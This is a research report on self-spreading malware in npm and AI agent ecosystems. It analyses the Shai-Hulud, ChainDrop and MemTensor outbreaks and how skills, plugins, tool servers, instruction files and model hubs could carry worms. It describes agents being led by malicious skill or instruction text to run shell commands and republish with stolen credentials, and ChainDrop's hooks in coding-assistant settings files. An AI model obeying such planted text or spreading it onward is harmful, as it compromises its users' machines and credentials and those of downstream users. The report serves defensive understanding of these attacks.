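# Worm propagation through AI agent tool, plugin and model hub ecosystems

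## What a worm needs, and how agents obtain tools, prompts and models

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads copies of itself to new victims without further action by its author. Worms first drew wide notice in 1988, when the Morris worm spread across the early internet. For decades afterwards, they mostly spread through flaws in network services or through email. In September 2025, one spread through npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers install shared code. A registry is a public service where anyone can publish software, or add-ons for AI agents, for others to install.

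An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. People extend their agents with instructions, tools and models made by strangers, which they now get from registries much as programmers get packages from npm. Whether a worm could spread through these registries depends largely on what happens when a user installs an item, whose access the item gets, and who receives what that user publishes next.

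### Three links

*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) defines a worm as a program that propagates itself across a network by exploiting "security or policy flaws in widely-used services". It reserves the word "virus" for code that infects files that do not move by themselves, and so needs a user to act before it can spread. The paper then loosens its definition of a worm to include code that hides its spread inside things the user was already doing. Installing a package is such an activity, so the looser definition covers a registry worm, which the strict one would exclude because somebody has to type the install command.

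Applying the word "worm" to agents stretches its definition a second time. IADC Lexicon's *Worm* reproduces a US government definition that requires a "self-contained program". A paragraph of English that an agent obeys and copies onward is not a program in the ordinary sense, but it behaves like one for the purposes of this report, so "worm" here covers malicious text as well as malicious software.

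A worm differs from a malicious package that is merely popular because it turns some of its victims into new publishers. Suppose an attacker publishes a package that steals passwords, and 100,000 people install it. Every copy came from one account, so the registry can cut off the supply by deleting one package. But if 50 of those people maintain packages themselves, and the malicious code uses their logins to release infected versions, there are now 50 more sources, each with its own users, some of whom also maintain packages. Weaver and colleagues called the two patterns one-to-many and many-to-many distribution. They noted that many-to-many distribution can be considerably faster, and that defenders can no longer stop it by taking down a single source.

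For a malicious item in a registry to complete one full cycle, three things have to happen in turn:

1. A computer runs the item, or an agent obeys it.
2. The item gains authority to publish, usually by finding a publishing credential: a token or login that lets its holder release new versions to a registry.
3. Other people pick up what it publishes.

GitHub, which runs npm, similarly divides recent attacks into initial compromise, credential theft and propagation. The 2025 worm met all the criteria. According to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the malware searched the environment it ran in for credentials, logged in to npm as the compromised developer, and published infected versions of other packages.

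Many attacks that resemble worms fail the test. A malicious add-on that empties a cryptocurrency wallet runs but publishes nothing. A thief who steals tokens and publishes the next infected package by hand has many victims, but the infection stops spreading when the thief stops publishing. Because a worm needs every link, breaking any one stops it. GitHub still warns that "there is no single security capability" that can stop these attacks, because a given control tends to close a link for some users and leave it open for the rest.

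### How a stranger's work reaches a user

An npm package is a folder of JavaScript code with a list of the other packages it needs. When a programmer installs a package, the npm program downloads it and everything on its list. Before July 2026, npm also ran any setup scripts in those packages during installation, with the programmer's permissions. GitHub called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). Version 12 of npm, announced in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), blocks the scripts unless the project explicitly allows them. It also requires explicit permission for dependencies fetched from a Git repository or an arbitrary web address, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). These restrictions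 apply only during installation, so a package's main code still runs when a program uses it.

Many developers automate their releases with a token that skips two-factor authentication. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), until August 2026 a thief with such a token could publish releases, create further tokens, add a new maintainer and take over the account. GitHub has since blocked the account changes, and it plans to end direct publishing with these tokens around January 2027.

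Skill registries distribute skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that teach an agent a task such as filling in a PDF form. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how an agent reads them. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a task seems to match, it reads the skill's main file, SKILL.md, and opens the other files if it needs them. It also decides whether to run the bundled scripts. A skill therefore typically does nothing until the user asks for something that resembles its description.

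Anyone with a GitHub account can publish a skill, and skills carry no cryptographic signature (Janus and Simpson, *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk*, HiddenLayer, 2026). ClawHub, one of the biggest registries, serves the OpenClaw agent and held tens of thousands of skills by mid-2026. Skills also circulate through code repositories, mirror sites and curated lists.

A skill's permissions depend on where the agent runs. The security company Pluto Security found that when a developer uses a skill through Anthropic's online interface, it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose programs cannot change the host machine's files. The company found that the same skill runs with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenClaw tells its users that skills run "with access to your tools and your data".

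Many skills arrive inside a plugin, an installable bundle for an agent that may contain skills, tool servers and scripts. Some of the scripts are hooks, which start automatically at set points in a session without the language model having to choose them. For most plugins, Claude Code lists what the plugin will add before the user confirms. A team can also enable a plugin for everyone who works in a shared repository, but according to Anthropic, each collaborator still has to install it.

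A tool server is a program that offers an agent actions or data, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Some tool servers run on the user's own machine. Red Hat warns that these may execute any code, and *Demystifying MCP (Model Context Protocol)*, by the security vendor Pynt, says they typically inherit the permissions of the program that launched them. Other tool servers run on a third party's computer, so their code doesn't run on the user's machine, but the language model still reads the text they send back.

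The official MCP Registry stores only metadata, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Each entry points to a package on npm, PyPI (the Python equivalent) or Docker Hub, or to the address of a remote server. A local tool server from npm is therefore exposed to the same risks as any other npm package. The documentation tells users to report a malicious server to the underlying package registry. Published entries cannot change, but the operator of a remote server can change what the server returns at any time.

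Claude Code asks the user to confirm trust in a new tool server, but Anthropic notes that this check is off in non-interactive runs, which suit automated jobs. The list of allowed servers is distributed with a project's source code, and Anthropic has stated that it does not audit the servers.

Shared prompts and instruction files need no registry. An instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md, is a text file that an agent reads at the start of each session and treats as its operator's wishes. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes how OpenClaw keeps operating rules in AGENTS.md and sets the agent's personality in a companion file, SOUL.md. A stranger's instructions get in when a user pastes a prompt from a website into the file, or copies a code repository that already contains one. *@Skills* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that teams put their working procedures in AGENTS.md because the agent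 always loads it. The agent reads the body of a skill, by contrast, only if the skill matches the user's request. Once the agent has loaded an instruction file, it acts on it with whatever permissions it has. Anyone who can write to a repository that other people copy can publish an instruction file.

The remaining setting is the model hub, a registry for trained models and datasets, chiefly Hugging Face. A trained model is mostly a very large table of numbers, and reading numbers does not run code. But some file formats can also hold code that runs when a program opens the file, with that program's permissions. Some models and datasets also come with scripts. An attack can also enter through a dataset's text, when an agent reads it or a developer uses it for training. According to OpenClaw, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal checks Hugging Face files by comparing their fingerprints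 with a database of known threats. This can identify a known malicious file but offers little protection against a new one.

### Code, text and the agent that joins them

Across these settings, a worm can spread through code that a computer executes or text that a language model follows. Code is more reliable because it does the same thing each time it runs. A model that reads a malicious instruction may follow it, ignore it or warn the user, and the outcome can change with the model and the rest of the conversation. Experiments with text therefore report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack completed every stage the researchers were testing.

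They also differ in how easily a scanner can find them. When OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub, it conceded that a skill that uses ordinary language to direct an agent towards harm "won't trigger a virus signature". The scan partly addresses this by using a language model to read the whole skill and summarise what it does. Janus and Simpson judged that ClawHub's audits catch known malware and suspicious web domains but miss subtler manipulation, such as an advertising link in every recommendation.

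When an agent has a shell (the program through which a user types commands to the computer), text it reads can lead it to run code. OpenClaw relies almost entirely on one general-purpose tool that runs shell commands, so a skill's author can write a command into the skill's text where other agents would need a purpose-built tool. If the machine also stores credentials for npm, GitHub or a skill registry, that command can publish with the owner's permissions. A program with write access can also alter an instruction file that the agent will read later.

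Janus and Simpson single out developers' workstations, where coding agents run beside source code, cloud keys and the tokens used for automated releases. The owners of these machines also publish their work. This matters for a worm because an agent with a shell and no publishing credential can wreck the machine it runs on, but it cannot release an infected version to anybody else.

### Dependencies, exposure and infection

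A dependency is something that a package, skill or model needs or builds on. Suppose a programmer installs a package called *calendar*, which uses *dates* for its arithmetic, and *dates* uses *padding* to line up its output. *Calendar* depends directly on *dates* and transitively, meaning through another dependency, on *padding*. Installing *calendar* therefore installs all three packages, and the programmer may never learn that *padding* exists.

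If an attacker takes over *padding*, everyone who uses *calendar* is exposed, meaning they can receive the malicious item through their dependencies, whether or not it ever runs. They are infected once the item has run or an agent has obeyed it, and it can use their access. Under older versions of npm, infection often followed exposure within seconds, because a setup script in *padding* ran as soon as the package arrived. With npm 12, programmers are exposed at download but infected only when they approve the script or run a program that calls *padding*'s code. A malicious skill may never infect an exposed user if no task matches its description. A map of dependencies therefore shows how many people an attack could reach, and the number of infections will usually be lower.

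Exposure also runs in one direction. An attacker who controls *padding* can reach the users of *dates* and *calendar*, but can't take over *padding* by controlling *calendar*. A worm can get around this by stealing maintainers' tokens. If someone who installs *calendar* also maintains an unrelated package with a million users, the worm can use that person's token to infect the package, even though no chain of dependencies connects it to *calendar*.

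Skills have the same structure in a looser form. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) maps three kinds of skill dependency: other skills, software packages, and outside services such as tool servers. Skills have no standard way to declare these dependencies, so users have no list to check. They would have to look through a skill's metadata, scripts and instructions, where a sentence may simply mention a package that the agent will need.

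Claude Code plugins can list other plugins, which Claude Code then installs. According to Anthropic, it will not by default fetch a listed plugin from a different marketplace, so the user must already have that plugin. This limits exposure, although a marketplace's owner can name other marketplaces to trust.

### Updates and copies

Weaver and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that programs which update themselves give a worm a quick way to start running, because nobody has to be persuaded to open anything. Repairs arrive through the same channel, so users who check for updates more often are more likely to receive a malicious release but also replace it sooner. In a hypothetical case, a malicious release stays available for six hours before the registry replaces it with a clean one, and users check for updates at random times. A quarter of those who check once a day will receive the malicious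 version and keep it for a day, while fewer than 4% of those who check once a week will receive it, but they will keep it for a week.

Default settings determine which of these groups most users belong to. By default, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces, but not plugins from third-party ones. Where one plugin depends on another, the dependency moves to each new release unless the plugin's author has set a permitted range of versions. To slow attacks without delaying repairs, GitHub's Dependabot service, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, has since July 2026 held back routine updates for three days while passing on security fixes immediately. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious release in the example above.

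At the other extreme, someone who copies a skill's folder into their own project stops receiving new versions, so neither a later infected release nor a fix can reach them. Jia and colleagues cite a complaint from Claude Code users that copied skills lose the record of their original repository, path and version. Without that record, a warning about the original can't be matched to its copies. They also found copies of a known malicious skill, *clawhub1*, in somebody else's repository. Removing the original from a registry does not remove such copies. An outbreak among copied skills would probably spread more slowly than one on npm and take longer to clear up.

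### The five settings against the three links

In the table, "structural" marks what follows from the way each setting works, and "open" marks what only evidence can settle.

| Setting | The item runs, or an agent obeys it | It gains authority to publish | Others pick up what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Structural: a package's code runs with the user's permissions. Open: how much the block on setup scripts helps. | Structural: developers' machines often hold publishing tokens. Open: what the limits due in 2027 will change. | Structural: new versions reach direct and transitive users. Open: how far and how fast. |
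| Skill registries, including plugins | Structural: the agent reads a matching skill and can run its scripts. Open: how often agents obey malicious text. | Structural: an agent with a shell can use credentials on the machine. Open: how many users of skills also publish them. | Structural: some plugins update automatically, while copied skills do not. Open: how densely skills depend on one another. |
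| Tool servers | Structural: a local server runs as code, and a remote one sends text to the model. Open: how often that text takes control. | Structural: a local server can reach whatever its launching program can. Open: whether any server has published copies of itself. | Structural: local servers spread as packages, and a remote operator's change reaches all users at once. Open: how many agents share the same servers. |
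| Shared prompts and instruction files | Structural: the agent reads the file in every session. Open: how often it follows a hostile one. | Structural: write access to a shared repository is enough. Open: whether agents copy such text onward reliably. | Structural: anyone who copies the repository receives the file. Open: how many hops the text survives. |
| Model and dataset hubs | Structural: some file formats run code on loading, and plain numbers do not. Open: how many people still load the risky formats. | Structural: code that runs can use a hub token if the machine holds one. Open: whether any malicious model has done so. | Structural: people build new models on published ones. Open: whether the harm passes into the new model. |

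## The npm worms of 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and October 2026, a family of worms called Shai-Hulud spread repeatedly through npm. Security companies, government agencies and some of the victims have published accounts of the outbreaks. These accounts are good evidence of how fast a worm can move through a registry and whose packages it reaches, but much weaker evidence of how many people it infects.

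### Shai-Hulud, September 2025

The biggest npm attack of September 2025, measured by downloads, took place on 8 September, when attackers added cryptocurrency-stealing code to 18 packages belonging to a maintainer who had been phished. Together the packages had more than 2.5 billion downloads a week, according to Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that defenders dealt with the attack within hours. The malicious code published nothing, so it did not spread beyond those 18 packages as a worm would.

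Six days later, GitHub received the first report of Shai-Hulud. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) describes how the worm entered through compromised maintainer accounts and ran from setup scripts in popular packages.

CISA's alert described malware that uses a developer's stolen npm credentials to publish altered versions of that developer's other packages, and every later outbreak has used some version of this loop. The original worm also stole GitHub tokens and keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, sent them to the attacker and posted them in a public GitHub repository. GitHub thought the variety of stolen credentials made the worm so dangerous, because attackers could have used the cloud keys and GitHub tokens for further attacks long after npm had recovered.

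GitHub ended the outbreak by removing more than 500 packages and blocking new uploads that contained known traces of the malware. CISA told developers to go back to package versions released before 16 September. Neither published a download total or the time of the last infected release.

CISA also reported over 500 compromised packages. Briefly's summary gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so CISA may have counted versions rather than packages. The same confusion between packages and versions occurred on a larger scale in August 2026.

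### Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025

The second outbreak began on 24 November 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) combined lists from seven security companies and counted 796 packages and 1,092 infected versions. Those packages had about 20 million weekly downloads, less than 1% of the total for the 18 packages in the cryptocurrency attack, although the worm reached 44 times as many packages.

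Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, traced the first infection to a malicious change in one of the AsyncAPI project's code repositories. The worm probably had other entry points. PostHog, one of the affected companies, later said that attackers had obtained its npm token through a malicious change to its own code.

Once the malware had a working npm token, it altered up to 100 of the victim's packages. The 796 altered packages could therefore have come from as few as eight publishing accounts. The real number of accounts was probably higher, since few people maintain 100 packages, but it may have been far below 796.

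This outbreak also produced the best count of victims so far. The malware stored what it stole in public GitHub repositories with the same description, so anyone could search for them. Datadog found more than 14,000 such repositories, belonging to over 500 users from more than 150 organisations, and called these figures a lower bound. When the malware found no GitHub login on a machine, it used an account stolen from somebody else, so one account could hide several victims. There were about 28 repositories per user, which could reflect this use of other people's accounts, repeated runs on the same machine, or both.

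If the malware found neither a usable GitHub account nor an npm token, it tried to delete everything in the user's home folder, so people it couldn't use to spread could suffer the worst immediate damage. NHS England also warned about this deletion.

Datadog saw the last infected release at 18:00 UTC on the first day and inferred that npm had probably intervened. By then, some infected versions had been available for several hours.

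### Mini Shai-Hulud, April and May 2026

In the first two outbreaks, malicious code was published mainly through maintainers' accounts and tokens. The 2026 attacks also targeted build pipelines, the automated services that test a project's code and release new versions. An early warning came in March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and stole developers' tokens. The Daily Perspective's *Blockchain-Backed Worm Spreads Across npm as Supply Chain Attacks Escalate* (2026) reported that the resulting worm, CanisterWorm, had infected at least 47 npm packages.

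A campaign its operators called Mini Shai-Hulud followed. The security company Socket dates its start to 29 April 2026 and suspects a group named TeamPCP, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. The campaign first hit a few packages related to the business software company SAP.

The next target was TanStack, a set of popular libraries for building web applications. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's own investigation. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. They used a proposed code change to tamper with TanStack's build pipeline, which already had permission to publish, so they could release the packages without stealing an npm token.

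The pipeline had that permission through trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a designated pipeline without the project storing a long-lived token. After the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, GitHub had urged maintainers to adopt trusted publishing as soon as possible. It removes a token that a worm could steal, but anyone who controls the pipeline can still publish.

Outside researchers detected the attack within about 20 minutes, before TanStack's own monitoring did. The project acknowledged that this was partly luck, because the malware accidentally broke some tests during publication and might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer.

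The worm spread well beyond TanStack, and the campaign also reached PyPI, the Python registry. Silva's *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* reports that Aikido counted 373 infected versions of 169 npm packages. Squawk had the most infected versions (87), followed by TanStack (83) and the automation company UiPath (66). SANS Internet Storm Center counted roughly 170 packages across npm and PyPI, with more than 500 million downloads. NHS England's *Supply Chain Attack Affecting Numerous npm and PyPI Packages* names two of the Python packages, one of which is the official library of the AI company Mistral.

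The worm had also reached software for agents. Three packages on Silva's list appear from their names to be MCP tool servers: *@squawk/mcp*, *cmux-agent-mcp* and *nextmove-mcp*. They had 15 infected versions between them. Because many tool servers are npm packages, a worm that was not designed for agents can still get into their tools by infecting someone who publishes one on npm.

A list of infected packages, such as Silva's, can miss victims that did not publish any. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, suffered a ransom incident as a result of the TanStack attack, but none of its packages appear on the list. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the intruders reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

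On 19 May, a second large wave came through a compromised maintainer account. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it released 639 malicious versions of packages from @antv, a family of charting tools, in one hour before defenders halted it. VPN Central's *Over 600 npm package versions hit in Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* lists several other affected groups of packages, including *@openclaw-cn*, apparently named after the OpenClaw agent.

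That month, people who said they belonged to TeamPCP published the worm's source code and invited others to modify it. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that several copycat campaigns followed. After that, similarities between two outbreaks were poor evidence that the same people were behind both.

### ChainDrop, August 2026

StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm releases, recorded much of the ChainDrop attack as it happened, so the timeline is unusually detailed. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, puts the first malicious change at 09:02 UTC on 4 August, when an attacker who controlled a maintainer's GitHub account added malware to the source code of *keyv*, a library for storing data. At 09:35, the project's own pipeline published the infected code as version 6.0.0. Between 10:09 and 10:28, the attacker released infected versions of ten more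 packages by the same maintainer, including *flat-cache* and *file-entry-cache*.

The first package infected by the worm itself appeared at 09:38, three minutes after the *keyv* release. Other organisations' packages followed from 10:12, and by 10:39 the worm had published under seven more namespaces, the prefixes organisations use to group their npm packages. By 13:20, Likhith had counted 433 packages infected by the worm, in addition to the 11 released through the maintainer's account.

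The first public warning came at 10:17, and npm began removing infected versions at 10:39. It restored the previous version of *keyv* at about 11:15, 100 minutes after the malicious one appeared. By 18:10, all 11 original packages were safe again, but the default downloads of two packages the worm had spread to were still infected, and the number of infected packages was still rising.

Most of the malicious releases relied on a setup script that ran during installation. Version 12 of npm, which blocks such scripts by default, had come out the month before, and Microsoft advised users to upgrade to it. Evidently, enough machines could still run the scripts for the worm to spread.

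The *keyv* release also carried a valid provenance record, a signed statement of which source code and pipeline produced a package. The record was accurate because the project's pipeline had built the package from the project's repository. But Likhith points out that the record could not prove that the maintainer had authorised the change. Silva had made the same point about the TanStack releases in May.

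#### Changes to the settings of AI coding assistants

ChainDrop could also spread through settings files for coding tools. Before releasing *keyv* 6.0.0, the attacker put settings files for Claude Code and Visual Studio Code (Microsoft's code editor) in the project's repository. These files made the programs start the malware when a developer began a session or opened the project. Microsoft found that the worm could use stolen GitHub credentials to add similar files to its victims' repositories.

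An ordinary npm worm reaches people who install a package. The altered settings could also reach someone who copied a project's source code and opened it, without installing anything from npm. Microsoft describes this as an "additional developer-to-developer infection path". Because this path is outside npm's control, removing every infected package from the registry would leave the altered repositories unchanged, and npm 12's block on setup scripts does not cover it. A developer who removed the infected package but overlooked the settings could later restart the malware.

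This part of the worm may have worked less well than the first reports suggested. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a sample and found that the Visual Studio Code settings led to working malware but the Claude Code settings did not. The number of people infected through either route is unknown.

The settings used hooks, so the worm did not need a language model to comply, and the model had no chance to refuse. ChainDrop is therefore evidence that worm authors see coding agents as a useful place to put ordinary code, but it is not evidence of whether an agent would obey malicious text and pass it on.

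### The cases of September and October 2026

In early September, an old version of the worm came back in four npm packages uploaded within an hour of one another. Aikido found that they contained exactly the same malware as the @antv wave. The gap in Aikido's title, *A Shai-Hulud npm payload came back 111 days later*, applies only to that version of the malware, since ChainDrop had struck a month earlier.

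The release was small but embarrassing for npm, which had begun holding each new package for five to 15 minutes while an automated system checked it for malware. Woollacott reports that Eriksen argued a scanner should not be expected to catch everything but should catch a worm whose digital fingerprint had been public for months. It is not known whether the four packages infected anyone.

In the most recent known case, on 8 October 2026, attackers released an infected version of the npm package for Tensorlake, an open-source development kit. According to *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026), it was available for a few hours before being removed from the registry, and a clean version followed. The malware looked for cloud credentials and for the configuration files of Claude and the AI coding tools Cursor, Kiro, Windsurf and Zed. These configuration files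 can hold the keys an agent uses to access its model and tool servers.

Cross also reports that the malware deleted the user's files if it detected that the owner had cancelled a stolen GitHub token. Victims normally cancel stolen tokens among their first steps, but these victims had to disconnect the machine and stop the malware first, which gave the thief more time to use the token. Likhith had warned of the same trap in ChainDrop, although Unit 42 found that the code to install the trap never ran in the sample it examined.

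The Tensorlake story calls for some caution because Cross's article dates the first appearance of Shai-Hulud to August 2026, almost a year too late. The article also names no other package that the Tensorlake release infected. The malware could copy itself, but there is no public evidence that it did so in this case.

### Counting packages, releases, downloads and victims

ChainDrop affected 444 packages according to Likhith and "over 1,300" according to TechRadar's headline. The gap comes mostly from confusing packages with releases. A package is a named project, such as *keyv*, and a release is one numbered version of it. A worm can publish many releases of the same package. In the May outbreak, one package from BeProduct accounted for 18 of Silva's 373 infected versions.

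TechRadar's article quotes Aikido as finding 868 packages "across 1381 versions", so its headline seems to give the number of versions as the number of packages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) uses the figure correctly, for "over 1,300 package versions". The 868 is also doubtful, because IT Pro, citing Aikido too, gives 444 packages with the same 1,381 versions, which matches Likhith's package count.

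Three other counts are close to Likhith's. The security company Integrity360 found 452 packages and 2,251 versions. Muncaster (2026) reported more than 430 packages in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, and Elastic Security Labs reported more than 400 in *Shai-Hulud strikes again*.

| Source | Packages | Infected versions | Downloads of the affected packages |
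|---|---|---|---|
| Likhith | 444 | 2,212 | Over 450 million a week for the three largest |
| Integrity360 | 452 | 2,251 | About 2 billion a month |
| TechRadar, quoting Aikido | 868 (headline: over 1,300) | 1,381 | 2 billion a month |
| IT Pro, citing Aikido | 444 | 1,381 | Over 2 billion |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Not given | Over 1,300 | 2 billion a month |
| Muncaster | Over 430 | Not given | 2 billion a month |
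| Elastic Security Labs | Over 400 | Not given | Over 1.3 billion a month |

The version counts still range from about 1,380 to 2,250, probably partly because the worm kept publishing while the companies were counting. Likhith also included dozens of infected versions for some packages, which other lists may have left out.

The download figures measure how popular the affected packages normally are, not how often anyone downloaded the malware. Likhith's 11 original packages had about 515 million downloads a week, or 2.2 billion a month. That is enough to account for the "two billion" in most reports, and the 433 packages that the worm infected by itself add very little to it.

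Suppose people downloaded *keyv* at its usual rate during the 100 minutes when the malicious version was the default. That would make about 1.5 million downloads, but the number of infections must have been much smaller, for several reasons:

- The usual rate covers every version of *keyv*. Version 6.0.0 was the first of a new series, and many projects accept only updates within the series they already use.
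- Build pipelines often download the same packages afresh each time they run, so one company can account for thousands of downloads.
- The most popular packages tend to arrive together. ESLint, a common tool for checking JavaScript code, uses both *flat-cache* and *file-entry-cache*, so one installation can add to both totals.
- On a machine that blocks setup scripts, the malware could arrive without running.

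Download figures can also understate exposure, because many companies keep their own copies of npm packages and a single download can supply a whole office. On balance, they are still best read as a loose upper limit.

Direct evidence of infection is scarce. Unit 42 saw ChainDrop run in ten separate environments and found 453 GitHub repositories of stolen data under five accounts. It also saw victims' machines on four continents connect to a web address the attackers had set up that day. Unit 42 can observe only part of the internet, so ten is a minimum.

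Most of ChainDrop's thefts would have left no public trace, so the gap between those five accounts and the 500 users affected by Shai-Hulud 2.0 doesn't show that ChainDrop had far fewer victims. The earlier worm routinely put stolen data on GitHub. ChainDrop normally sent it, encrypted, to the attackers' own server and used GitHub only as a fallback.

### How far a stolen credential reaches

Every infected package in these outbreaks belonged to someone whose account, token or pipeline the attackers or the worm had used. In ChainDrop, the worm infected 433 packages, 141 of them in the namespace of the software company ServiceTitan. The five namespaces with the most infected packages accounted for 84% of the total. Microsoft notes that one stolen token can be enough to release malicious versions of every package its owner may publish. A single theft may therefore explain all 141 ServiceTitan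 infections.

The outbreak of 444 packages could have come from a short chain of infections, in which a few happened to reach publishers with a great many packages. The record fits that explanation as well as it fits a long chain in which each package passed the worm to the next. Likhith's list contains 14 namespaces and 26 packages that belong to none, so there were probably dozens of separate publishers at most. The number of packages that one credential can change may matter as much for stopping a worm as the number of people who install them.

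Popular packages also help a worm spread faster. ChainDrop started in packages that developers' machines and build pipelines download constantly, and it reached another publisher within three minutes. If a worm starts in an obscure package, days may pass before another maintainer installs it.

Shai-Hulud 2.0 infected nearly twice as many packages as ChainDrop, although its packages had about a twenty-fifth of the downloads. Popularity therefore does not determine the eventual size of an outbreak. A popular package seems to shorten the time until the worm reaches another publisher, but the number of packages infected seems to depend more on who that publisher is.

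GitHub removed packages and blocked uploads in September 2025, and npm removed infected versions again in 2026. No large outbreak is known to have ended because the worm ran out of victims, so these cases don't show how far any of the worms would have spread without intervention.

They also give a biased picture of how often worms succeed, because security companies write about outbreaks large enough to notice. A worm that infected 20 people, none of whom had permission to publish anything, would look like ordinary password-stealing malware, if anyone found it at all. Some smaller cases hint at how common this might be. In June 2026, the security company JFrog found a worm called IronWorm in 36 npm packages. According to Daily Security Review's *IronWorm Rust Malware Hits 36 npm Packages in Supply Chain Attack*, all 36 traced back to one compromised account. IronWorm was built to spread,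 but the package count doesn't show that it reached a second publisher.

The bias could also run in the opposite direction. TanStack's attackers exposed themselves partly by breaking tests, and a slower or more careful worm might still be undiscovered. Outbreaks since the source code's release in May 2026 are also not independent, so a run of successful attacks may largely reflect one effective design.

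The most useful figure for predicting the next outbreak would be the share of infected users whose credentials let the worm publish something new. Calculating it requires a count of everyone infected, including the many who maintain no packages and appear on no list. Even for Shai-Hulud 2.0, the outbreak with the best data, Datadog could give only a minimum for that count.

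## Malicious skills, plugins and shared prompts found in public registries

The npm worms reached a few tools for AI agents because those tools are npm packages. Other attackers have targeted agents directly by publishing malicious skills, plugins, tool servers and prompts. Most of these items only steal from whoever installs them, but a few contain code or instructions for spreading.

No confirmed worm appears to have spread from skill to skill through a registry so far. None of the incidents below did, and the examples in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) all come from package registries. Such a worm could still exist undetected. Security companies check new npm releases within minutes, but a skill that agents copied between private folders would leave no public release to check.

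Nearly all the figures come from security vendors. They have the samples, but they also have a commercial reason to make the problem look large, and they often count different things from one another.

### Self-replication observed

The only agent tools that a worm is known to have infected are npm packages. In May 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud worm infected three packages that appear to be MCP tool servers. It relied on npm's ordinary mechanisms and needed nothing specific to agents.

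Malicious skills turn up in places where their authors may never have put them. *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), from the security laboratory of the Chinese technology company Tencent, mentions malicious ClawHub skills that reappeared on independent marketplaces such as skills.sh. Like the *clawhub1* copies that Jia and colleagues found, these may have got there because people and mirror sites routinely copy skills. This kind of spread involves no self-replication and stops when people stop copying.

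### Able to replicate, with no known spread

#### The MemTensor compromise

MemTensor develops MemOS, open-source software that gives language models and agents long-term memory. On 23 September 2026, attackers released infected versions of two MemTensor packages: an npm plugin that connects OpenClaw to MemTensor's memory service, and MemoryOS, a Python package on PyPI. 林 (2026), in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, put the attack between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC. Zanki (2026) published a warning at 09:16, in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*.

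On npm, the infected versions were 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25, with clean versions in between. 林 thought the attackers were testing their malware. MemTensor could also have published the clean versions itself, in which case the two sides were replacing each other's releases. Antipov (2026) noted in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that the infected versions were the newest when researchers found them, so an ordinary install command could fetch them.

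The attackers changed MemTensor's own release pipelines to extract the npm and PyPI tokens used to publish its packages, according to the security company SafeDep, cited in The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). 林 reported that the changes came through a maintainer's GitHub account. How the attackers got write access was still unconfirmed on 28 September, according to Antipov.

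StepSecurity found that the npm plugin started the malware when OpenClaw's gateway started, and again whenever the plugin looked up a memory. During a lookup, the plugin also passed the user's prompt to the malware. The Python package started the malware as soon as a program loaded the package. Neither package used a setup script, so npm 12's block on such scripts offered no protection. The plugin's code ran regardless of the language model's output, so the attack did not require the model to follow malicious instructions.

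Once running, the malware searched for credentials for cloud services, code repositories and registries, including npm, PyPI and Hugging Face. StepSecurity pointed out that a memory plugin runs inside a process that may inherit valuable credentials. On a developer's machine, some of those credentials can be used to publish software.

SafeDep also found that the malware contained templates for installing itself in npm packages, Python packages and GitHub's automated workflows. A victim who published to both the npm and Python registries could therefore have spread the infection from one to the other.

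It is unclear whether the malware would have done this unprompted, because SafeDep also found that it accepted tasks from a server the attackers controlled. It would qualify as a worm if it published whenever it found a suitable login, but not if each new infection required the attackers to send a task. The public accounts establish that the functions existed, but not what would have triggered them.

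On the day of the attack, The Hacker News reported that it was unclear whether other packages were affected. Five days later, Antipov reported that the two MemTensor packages were still the only confirmed cases. Aikido had searched for public repositories where the malware had inserted its workflow or launch code, and found none. By then the infected npm versions were gone, and PyPI again offered the previous version of MemoryOS as the latest.

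This case clearly showed the first link, and the malware searched for what the second required. Nobody has found evidence of the third, but Aikido could not search private repositories, and stolen tokens remain useful until their owners revoke them.

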